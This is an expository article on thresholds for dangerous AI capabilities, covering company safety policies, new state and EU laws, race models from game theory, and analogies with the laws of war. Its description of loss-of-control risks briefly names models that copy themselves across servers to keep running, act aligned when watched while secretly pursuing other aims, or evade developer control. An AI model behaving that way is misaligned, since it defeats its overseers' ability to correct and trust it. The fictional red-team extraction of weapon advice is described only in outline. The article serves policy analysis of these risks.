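# Shared and Unilateral Thresholds for Dangerous AI Capabilities

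## What a capability threshold is and who can set one

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which a rule requires stronger safeguards, a delay or a halt. AI companies wrote most of these thresholds in safety policies that they began to publish in 2023, and several governments now require such policies by law. A threshold can bind one company or many. If it binds only one, that company may hold back a model while a rival sells a very similar one.

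### Frontier developers and dangerous capabilities

The companies concerned are frontier developers, meaning those that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Legislators chose computing power as a more precise test. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A *large* frontier developer also has, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These figures determine only which companies the law covers, and finding out how dangerous a given model is requires separate testing.

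A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable or cause very large harm. The evaluation group METR compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three most common concerns were help with biological weapons (which many companies group with chemical ones), cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some companies also look for signs that they could lose control of a model. Such a model might copy itself across servers and earn money to keep running, or it might appear to share its developers' aims when watched but secretly pursue others.

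California's legislators started from the harm instead. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The statute does not list automated AI research, perhaps because such research harms nobody directly. The worry is that it would speed up AI development. Taken far enough, automated research becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, and developers would then have little time to prepare safeguards against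 other dangers.

### From test to decision

Most company policies contain some version of an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are. Part of the appeal is that people with opposite forecasts can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models soon also expects the safeguards soon, while a skeptic expects the developer to do little more than run the tests.

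Suppose a fictional developer, Northgate, plans to train a model called Heron. Before training starts, Northgate writes down a threshold much like the one in Karnofsky's worked example. Heron would cross it if it could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging biological weapon. Northgate also writes down two restrictions that would then apply. It may release the model only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from extracting the advice, and it may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Theft matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse.

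Northgate then tests Heron. Nobody can run the most direct experiment, which would give novices a laboratory and Heron, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and search engines. Northgate starts instead with a quicker test, a set of written biology questions that are strictly easier than advising a weapon maker. Its testers work hard to get Heron's best performance, since a model may do poorly with one set of prompts and well with another. A poor score would have let Northgate stop there. Heron scores well, but it may have memorized similar questions during training. Northgate therefore runs a slower trial in which novices attempt the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless microbe, half of them with Heron's help. The novices who had Heron's help do clearly better.

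Deciding whether Heron has crossed the threshold still takes judgment, because a harmless microbe is only a stand-in. Northgate's rule includes a buffer for this situation, requiring safeguards once the results suggest that the capability is near. Its safety chief therefore declares the threshold crossed. Engineers train Heron to refuse dangerous requests, add a second model to detect them, and tighten security around the weights. Then a red team, a group whose job is to break the defenses, gets the forbidden advice out of Heron in two days. Under its own rule, Northgate must now hold Heron back, and it probably has to pause work on any stronger model.

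Suppose a rival with no such rule releases a model as capable as Heron the following week. Northgate loses customers because it kept its promise, and a novice who wants the advice can still get it from the rival.

### From company policies to law

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by mid-2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds for intolerable risk "with input from trusted actors", a phrase that *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) highlights. Each company went on to write its own thresholds. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published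 policies. Nine of them contained capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which the company would halt development.

Legislators then built on what the companies had written. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties from January 1, 2027; the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers can already register, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE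 Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law that adds yearly independent audits from 2028, which DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls a first among the states. DLA Piper dates the rest of that law to January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the framework duty in 2028 too. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from a year later, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and have the model withdrawn. Fines run up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

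### Four kinds of rule

Northgate's rule could take several forms. A unilateral restriction would bind Northgate whatever its rivals do. A competitor-dependent commitment would also be Northgate's own promise, but Northgate would hold Heron back unless a rival had already released something equally dangerous. A voluntary shared threshold would be a single text that Northgate and its rivals write together and all sign. A legislature could also write the text and impose it on every developer in its jurisdiction.

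| Kind of rule | Who defines the threshold | Who decides that a model has crossed it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral restriction | The developer | The developer | Damage to its reputation; a fine where the law makes its own policy binding |
| Competitor-dependent commitment | The developer, by reference to its rivals | The developer, which must also judge what its rivals have done | Damage to its reputation, if outsiders can tell a breach from a permitted exception |
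| Voluntary shared threshold | The developers together | Each developer for itself, or an adjudicator they appoint | Whatever they agreed, such as publicity, exclusion, or freedom for the others to stop complying |
| Threshold set by law | A legislature or regulator | A regulator or court, often working from the developer's own tests | Fines, orders to correct, removal of the model from the market |

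A developer needs nobody's consent for a unilateral restriction, so it can make the restriction as strict as it likes and start at once. The weakness is that one company makes all the judgments. When Google reported in 2025 that a Gemini model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but objected that Google alone had decided where the threshold lay, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. The developer also has a reason to find that its model falls just short of the threshold, since finding otherwise may prevent a release. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026.

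Commitments that depend on competitors' behavior can loosen or tighten a developer's safeguards. A footnote in Anthropic's earlier policies allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The 2026 version adds a promise to try to match any rival whose safeguards prove more effective, where the cost is comparable. If every developer had only the loosening clause, the least careful one could release all the others from their promises, whereas the matching clause alone would lead the others to strengthen their safeguards to match the most careful developer's. To apply either clause, a developer must know what its rivals are doing internally, which it usually learns from what they choose to publish.

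The Seoul commitments are the nearest thing in this history to a voluntary shared threshold, but they fall short of one because the twenty companies accepted a common procedure and left each signatory to set its own levels. A shared threshold would need common wording for the capability, a common consequence for crossing it, and some agreement on who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. Without that agreement, two companies could sign the same wording, run different tests and reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models.

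Thresholds set by law are rarer than the list of statutes suggests. California and New York require a large frontier developer to describe the thresholds it uses. The statutes define the harm to be avoided, such as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but let the developer decide what level of capability brings that harm close. DLA Piper reads the three state laws as rules about transparency and reporting, with little in them that restricts what a company may build or release. The laws do change the last column of the table. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one where a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", which makes a unilateral restriction enforceable. The developer may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and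 a justification within 30 days.

Under this design, a company is fined for breaking its own promises, so promising more increases its risk of being fined, and a careful lawyer might advise it to promise less. The counterargument is that legislators could not write good thresholds themselves. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

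European regulators have gone somewhat further. Providers of the most advanced models must act against risks that include cyberattack and loss of human control, and the AI Office can examine models itself, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). But the code of practice that details these duties asks each signatory to define its own risk tiers. METR notes that the tiers must be measurable and that at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Two companies can meet both conditions with quite different tiers.

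### The question in its precise form

Suppose there are five frontier developers of roughly equal ability. Northgate could keep a strict rule while the other four do as they please, or all five could keep the same, weaker rule. The shared rule might set a higher threshold, so that safeguards arrive later. Or it might set the same threshold but require lighter safeguards, or only a public report where Northgate would have halted. Which arrangement makes catastrophic harm from all five developers' models, taken together, less likely?

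The comparison has to cover all five companies because a rule that makes Northgate's models safer does little for the public if the danger comes from another company's models. It also has to compare rules that developers actually follow. If five companies sign a common threshold and two quietly ignore it, the public is protected only by the compliance of the other three, who may not know that the two are ignoring it.

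Northgate could avoid the choice by signing the common rule and keeping its own stricter one. The choice matters when the stricter rule puts Northgate so far behind that it no longer builds frontier models, or when Northgate uses the common rule as an excuse to drop to the level everyone else has accepted.

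## When a weaker common rule beats a stricter private one

How much Northgate's strict rule protects the public depends on how its rivals respond. They might use Northgate's delay to overtake it, carry on as before, or slow down too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, has two standard puzzles for this situation. A shared threshold would have to achieve something different in each.

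### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose Northgate and one rival each choose between holding back a risky model and racing to release it. The table lists Northgate's payoff first, in whatever units a company uses to measure success.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Northgate holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Northgate races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Northgate gets more by racing whatever the rival does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. The rival has the same payoffs, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and many people in the industry describe their position in these terms. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no lab is in a position to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs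 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Signing a common rule does not solve the problem by itself, because each company could still get 5 by breaking it while the other complies. Something has to make racing less attractive, such as a fine or the prospect that the rival will retaliate later.

The 5 could instead be a 2, for example if a company that races alone could cause a disaster that ruins it along with everyone else. Northgate would then prefer to hold back if the rival does (3 rather than 2), but would still prefer to race if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. If Northgate thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back has the higher expected payoff when 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 50 percent. A shared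 threshold could then work without penalties, as long as it makes each company confident enough that the other will hold back.

Which puzzle fits real developers depends largely on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked this out for two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. λ measures the danger of racing. The two firms can sustain a safe pace if λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), and they can get stuck in a race if λ is at most (1 − *g*)α. The term 1 − *g* is the extra speed that a firm gains by racing. When both race, each loses part of the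 profit from that speed to the other's progress, so the first threshold uses α − β. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up the full profit from that speed, so the second uses α.

With *g* = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing, and only the public would want them to stop. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Fudenberg and Koh's example at 0.9, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but it is enough to discourage a leader from slowing alone. Above 1, racing forever is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so a private rule can benefit the firm that adopts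 it.

These results assume that each firm can see the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain why AI companies might race to the bottom on safety when drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, mostly do not. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for safety failures. AI companies pay less because their customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm would fall on people who are not customers, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. AI companies are then tempted to rush if being first is valuable, though the paper notes that companies entering a market later often do better.

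They list five factors that make cooperation more likely, four of which correspond to payoffs in the table. Companies can raise the payoff for holding back together (3) or for holding back alone (0). They can also lower the payoff for racing alone (5) or for racing together (1). The fifth factor is trust, the probability *p*. A private rule mostly affects trust, while a common rule with penalties can also lower the payoff for racing alone, which is what a prisoner's dilemma requires.

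### How a race lowers safety

A company can choose how careful to be, not just whether to be careful, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

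In the first case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *se*ε/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five. If enmity is halved to *e* = 0.5, two teams take every precaution.

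If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. The runner-up is indifferent when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes only a tenth of full precautions.

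In the model, the teams are safest when none of them knows anything, which is a problem for proposals that developers publish their test results. A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), is more encouraging. It studies states racing for a dangerous military technology. States that learn about each other may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. In most of the cases the paper considers, public information is less risky than private information.

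### When developers spend safety gains on speed

A common rule might require every developer to adopt better safeguards without limiting how fast it builds. Part of the benefit could then be lost to risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become safer, as some drivers may do once they wear seatbelts. Robert Trager and four co-authors modeled this in 2022, and Modeling Cooperation, a group that turned their work into an interactive web app, explains it in plain terms. Risk compensation ordinarily only reduces the gain in safety, but a company in a race also has the motive of beating its rivals, and the gain can then disappear completely.

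Whether a better safeguard lowers overall risk depends on how much more performance a company can still gain by accepting danger. A somewhat careful company has held some performance back for the sake of safety, so with a better safeguard it may release a more powerful model at the same overall risk. A reckless company has already pushed performance about as far as it can, so the safeguard does lower its risk. Small safety improvements may therefore do more good in a reckless industry than in a fairly careful one.

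*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much of the benefit of better safety research is lost when three labs respond by speeding up. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that advances faster is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have. In the baseline, each lab spends half its computing power on capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period of rapid progress is 75 percent. That figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is an illustration more than an estimate. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent if the labs kept the same speed, but they speed up and it falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, the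 labs' extra speed cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

This affects what a shared threshold should require, because developers can turn the safety gain directly into faster development if crossing it triggers only safeguards, but not if it triggers a delay.

### Three developers, two rules

Suppose an industry has three developers, each with a 5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so a catastrophe at one company does not change the chance of one at another. The chance that all three avoid a catastrophe in a given year is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 14.3 percent.

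Northgate now adopts a strict private rule and cuts its own risk to 1 percent. If its rivals do nothing, the total risk falls to about 10.7 percent. But if they gain ground while Northgate waits and build stronger models sooner than they otherwise would, their risk might rise to 7 percent each. The total would then be about 14.4 percent, which eliminates the benefit of Northgate's rule.

A common rule that brings all three down to 3 percent gives a total of about 8.7 percent, clearly better than Northgate's private rule even though it is three times as loose. A common rule of 4.5 percent gives about 12.9 percent, which is worse than the private rule if rivals don't react to it. The two rules break even when the common rule is set at about 3.7 percent.

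That figure moves with the rivals' reaction:

| Rivals' risk after Northgate cuts its own to 1% | Total risk under the private rule | A common rule does better if it brings everyone below |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (they follow part of the way) | 8.8% | 3.0% |
| 5% (no reaction) | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| 6% (they gain some ground) | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| 7% (they gain more) | 14.4% | 5.0% |

When risks are this small, the combined risk is close to their sum, so the two approaches can be compared by the average risk per developer. With one developer at 1 percent and two at 5, the average is 3.7 percent, and a common rule is safer if it brings every developer below that. In the bottom row, even a common rule that changed almost nothing would be safer, provided Northgate accepted it *instead of* its private rule.

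### What decides the comparison

Nobody has measured how much rivals would speed up. In Gan's model, when one lab cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, its rivals slow down too, but only from 50 percent of theirs to 35. The total risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas the same limit on all three labs would bring it to 6 percent. Even a common cap of 10 percent, more than 150 times as loose as the lone lab's limit, does slightly better than that lab acting alone, with a risk of 52 percent. These results depend on the model's inputs, and the difference between racing and a common rule shrinks a good deal if one starts from a catastrophe risk of 25 percent.

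Even in this model, rivals do not always slow down. Their higher chance of winning the prize gives them more to lose from a catastrophe, but it also makes each extra month of lead worth more to them. Gan finds that, starting from equal positions, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each lab keeps anyway, where *N* is the number of labs. This threshold is three times that value for three labs and eight times for four, so rivals are more likely to respond to restraint by speeding up when there are more labs.

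Even if no other company reacts, a single careful company controls less of the danger as the number of developers grows. In the invented industry, a common rule would have to come down to about 3.0 percent to match Northgate's cut to 1 percent if there were two companies, but only to 4.2 percent with five and 4.6 percent with ten.

So far each company's risk has counted equally, but that is wrong for some dangers. A would-be weapon maker whom Heron refuses can turn to the model with the weakest safeguards. Suppose the total risk equals that of the least careful developer. Northgate's cut to 1 percent then achieves nothing, because the others are still at 5 percent, while even the weak common rule of 4.5 percent helps a little. Loss of control might work the other way. If the most capable AI system is the dangerous one, as in the racing model, where only the winner's safety counts, a strict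 rule at the leading company protects everyone as long as that company stays ahead.

A careful company can delay a release and still be first only if its lead is longer than the delay, so it can wait six months with a one-year lead but not with a two-week one. Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close together. Outsiders might try to protect a careful leader with subsidies, but Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that this does not reliably improve safety unless the leader is much more careful than its competitors.

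How trailing companies behave also depends on how far behind they are. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a model of competing states, a state that is well behind or only moderately hostile waits to deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile state that is fairly close cuts corners, and letting it catch up makes everyone safer. Human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A leader that slows alone may therefore give a frustrated rival less reason to cut corners for a while. If the rival overtakes it, the former leader then has a reason to cut corners, and its private rule becomes harder to keep.

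Hostility depends partly on what the winner gets. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and gives the one that loses safely a payoff of 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is close to zero, losing safely is almost as good as winning, so a country has little reason to gamble.

Finally, some developers may refuse to join. If the invented industry had a fourth company, also at 5 percent, the total risk without any rule would be 18.5 percent. If the original three agreed on 3 percent and the fourth stayed outside, the total would fall to 13.3 percent. The outsider would have to more than double its own risk, to almost 11 percent, to cancel the gain. The gain is therefore fairly robust, unless misuse is the main danger, because a terrorist may need only the outsider's model. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear handing the lead to China,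 where developers release models that anyone can download and run. Anthropic has expressed a similar worry about its competitors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as writing that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it when rivals react strongly.

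### The lowest level everyone accepts

The main argument against shared rules is that any company can refuse to sign, so the rule tends to settle at a level the least willing company will accept. If that company will not go below 4.5 percent, the common rule is 4.5 percent, and the public would have been better off with Northgate's private rule and no reaction from rivals.

A weak rule could also cause harm that would not occur without it. Without the rule, Northgate has to justify each risky release on its merits. Once the rule exists, Northgate can point out that a release meets the industry standard, even if a careful firm would have turned that release down. Its investors may ask why it spends money going further, and an executive who wants to refuse a release has one less argument for doing so.

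The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits this objection fairly well. Six AI and chip companies signed it in September 2026, promising safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, though the audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. The terms are consistent with the companies settling for what the most reluctant signatory would accept, but they do not prove that this happened.

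The objection is right about bargaining, but its conclusion is weaker because Northgate can sign the common rule and keep its own. If the rivals come down to 4.5 percent and Northgate stays at 1, the total is about 9.7 percent, which is better than under the private rule alone. The earlier figure of 12.9 percent is higher only because it assumes Northgate drops to the common level, so a good agreement would explicitly define the common rule as a minimum.

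Judging by the racing model, a minimum might even make it easier for Northgate to stay above it. Armstrong and colleagues did not include a common rule, but adding one is simple. Suppose that enmity is 1 and the leader's lead is 0.1. Without a rule, the leader can go no higher than a safety level of 0.1, because the runner-up would otherwise undercut it. If a rule bars every team from going below 0.5, the leader can go up to about 0.6 and still win. This works only if the runner-up obeys, and a real leader rarely knows its lead so exactly.

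Reluctant companies may also accept more than the objection implies, at least while the threshold is far away. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, argue that some disputes about slowing AI research come from different predictions about how far automation can go, and that concrete thresholds might let the two sides compromise. A company that never expects to reach a threshold loses little by agreeing to stop there. It may well try to renegotiate once its models get close, which is a reason to settle the terms early.

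Where voluntary bargaining stalls, a legislature can set the minimum without the consent of the least willing company, although that company can still lobby. Outside enforcement seems to help industry schemes too. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, run by the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

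## What the laws of war suggest about shared limits and escalation

The laws of war are rules shared by enemies, and no authority reliably enforces them. Philosophers disagree about whether such rules should require everything morality does or only what both sides will accept. This disagreement resembles the choice between Northgate's strict private rule and a weaker shared one. The philosophers were writing about soldiers and states, so their arguments apply to AI developers at most by analogy.

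### Rules for starting a war and for fighting it

Just-war theory is a middle position between pacifism, which rejects all war, and realism, which holds that morality does not apply to war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists six traditional conditions for going to war. The war must respond to the right kind of injury (just cause), and it must be fought by a body that has the authority to fight it and is really pursuing that cause. It must have a reasonable chance of success and do more good than harm (proportionality), and there must be no less harmful way to achieve its end (last resort). Once the war begins, soldiers may intentionally attack only military targets. The harm they foresee to civilians must be proportionate to the military advantage, and they must use the least harmful means that will work.

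Killing someone who threatens your life is proportionate, but it is unnecessary if you could knock the attacker out instead. Proportionality compares an act with doing nothing, while last resort compares it with every other way of dealing with the threat. Suppose a war would probably kill 1,000 people and save 5,000. It looks proportionate, but it fails the test of last resort if a blockade would save as many people and kill only 200. Most philosophers would not simply add up deaths like this, because they also care who is responsible for the threat and which harms are intended.

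Some developers argue that they must keep building because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. This may show that racing is better than dropping out. But racing would still fail the test of last resort if the developer could have negotiated a common limit and did not try.

### McMahan's case against equal rules

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) defends the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill each other, even if one side is the aggressor. McMahan rejects this view in *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004). A bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun cannot plead self-defense, and McMahan thinks the same is true of soldiers who invade another country. They may have an excuse if their government deceived or coerced them, but that does not make the killing permissible.

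McMahan's deeper morality is therefore much stricter than the law on soldiers who fight for an unjust cause. It is looser in one respect, because under it some civilians could be legitimate targets. His example is the executives of the United Fruit Company, who persuaded the American government to organize a coup in Guatemala in 1954. McMahan holds them at least as responsible for the killing as the soldiers who carried it out.

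Yet McMahan does not want the law to copy this morality, at least for now. Most soldiers believe their cause is just, so both sides would claim any permission the law gave only to the just side. In *Laws of War*, he concludes that the law must deny even defenders some acts that morality would occasionally permit. He also opposes punishing soldiers merely for fighting in an unjust war. No court could give a whole army fair trials, the winners would be tempted to use them for revenge, and soldiers who feared punishment might refuse to surrender.

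A threshold that responsible developers could cross earlier than others would run into the same difficulty, because every developer can call itself the responsible one. A common rule may therefore have to hold Northgate back in some cases where it could have gone ahead safely.

### The case for rules that both sides accept

Yitzhak Benbaji goes further than McMahan and argues that equal rules can change what soldiers are morally allowed to do. *The Moral Power of Soldiers to Undertake the Duty of Obedience* (Benbaji 2011) starts from states that want to protect their people. All would prefer a world without armies to one in which every state is armed, but each would most like to keep its own army while the others disarm, and nobody can enforce disarmament. The next best arrangement is for states to defend themselves and each other against aggressors. Benbaji thinks this requires obedient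 armies, which states would not have if soldiers first had to judge whether each war was just.

States therefore accept a rule that lets soldiers on both sides fight. If the rule is fair and leaves everyone better off in expectation, soldiers who enlist accept it and give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers. Benbaji compares this to a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. A limit of 40 would save some of the people who die on the road, but drivers who don't know in advance who will die might still choose 70.

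A stricter rule can also require information that nobody has. Benbaji (2008), in *A Defense of the Traditional War Convention*, imagines a country that has just suffered a surprise attack and can strike back at enemy soldiers while they sleep. The soldiers knew nothing of the attack, though they will presumably join the war later. If only those responsible for the aggression were legitimate targets, the defenders might have to spare these soldiers or find out how threatening each one was.

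Benbaji and Daniel Statman later extended the argument to the United Nations Charter and the rest of the law of armed conflict, according to *War by Agreement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Other defenders of the existing laws rely more directly on consequences. Henry Shue and Jeremy Waldron are among those who judge the laws of war by their long-run results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Mavrodes, in *Conventions and the Laws of War*, treats civilian immunity as part of a useful convention, not as an independent moral rule. Waldron (2018), in *Deep Morality and the Laws of War*, stresses that people have to apply these laws amid fear, confusion and violence. He also warns that the laws are fragile, so critics may weaken them without offering anything better.

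### Does the looser rule prevent more harm?

The argument from consequences has five premises:

1. Each side believes that it is in the right, and no impartial judge can correct it in time.
2. Each side will keep a costly limit only if it expects the other to keep it too.
3. More parties will keep a looser, equal rule than a stricter one.
4. The extra compliance prevents more harm than the looser wording allows.
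5. The rule does not encourage harm that would not otherwise have happened.

McMahan accepts that soldiers and governments are poor judges of their own cause, so he proposes an impartial international court to rule on whether wars are legal, preferably while they are under way or even before they start. Soldiers could then consult its rulings, and the law could begin to treat the two sides differently. An adjudicator that all developers trusted could similarly make finer distinctions than a rule each developer applies to itself. The case for a loose common rule is therefore strongest where no such adjudicator exists.

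McMahan says it is rational for each side to keep the conventions of war only if the other does, and that a breach by one may release the other from them. This is too general for AI developers, whose need for reciprocity depends on the commitment. Northgate has its own reasons to protect its model from thieves, whatever its rivals do. It is much more likely to need its rivals to reciprocate if it commits to a long delay, because it could lose its lead.

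A breach need not end the whole agreement. On Benbaji and Statman's account, the agreement defines how the injured side may respond. Usually it may retaliate only in limited ways, but it may respond in kind to weapons of mass destruction. In *Response to Five Critics*, they add that the agreement still binds both sides after one has illegally started a war. Developers could likewise agree in advance on how they may respond to a violation, so that one company's early release would not free the others from every safeguard.

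It is harder to establish whether a looser rule attracts more compliance. McMahan argues in *Killing in War* that if soldiers refused to fight unless they reasonably believed in their cause, there would be fewer unjust wars and fewer dead soldiers. Benbaji replies that aggressors would produce more propaganda. He argues that defenders would suffer too, because a pilot might wrongly suspect that a justified first strike was aggression and refuse to fly. Threats that deter an attack would also become less credible. But Benbaji admits that this is speculation and that neither he nor McMahan is qualified to assess the risks. The evidence about developers is no better, since it comes largely from models whose authors chose the inputs.

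The earlier comparison of private and common rules can be extended to cheating. If Northgate's private rule removes 90 percent of its own risk and four equally risky rivals carry on as before, a common rule that replaces it must remove more than 18 percent of each company's risk to reduce total risk further. If two of the five companies ignore the common rule, it must remove more than 30 percent of the risk from each of the other three. A loose common rule can therefore still do better than the private one despite considerable cheating, but not if it requires almost no reduction in risk.

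The last premise may be the weakest. In a passage of *Killing in War* quoted by the Mises Institute, McMahan observes that soldiers find it easier to fight without qualms when they believe that nobody does wrong merely by taking part in an unjust war. A common threshold could likewise ease an engineer's doubts about a release it permits. McMahan answers that the law does not replace conscience, and that soldiers should still refuse to fight unless they are confident the war is just. An engineer could reason the same way, but only if the company lets its staff object to releases that meet the common threshold.

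### How a conspicuous line restrains escalation

Rivals can sometimes agree on a limit without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They chose these answers because they expected the other person to think of them too, not because the answers were better in themselves. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

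Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) applies the idea to limited war, in which each side holds back some of its power. A retreating army may make its stand at a river because both sides can see that it is a natural place to stop. If the army retreats farther, the enemy has no reason to expect it to stop at any particular field. Similarly, both sides can recognize a rule of "no gas", while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Even if an army that uses a little gas intends to stop there, its enemy cannot know that.

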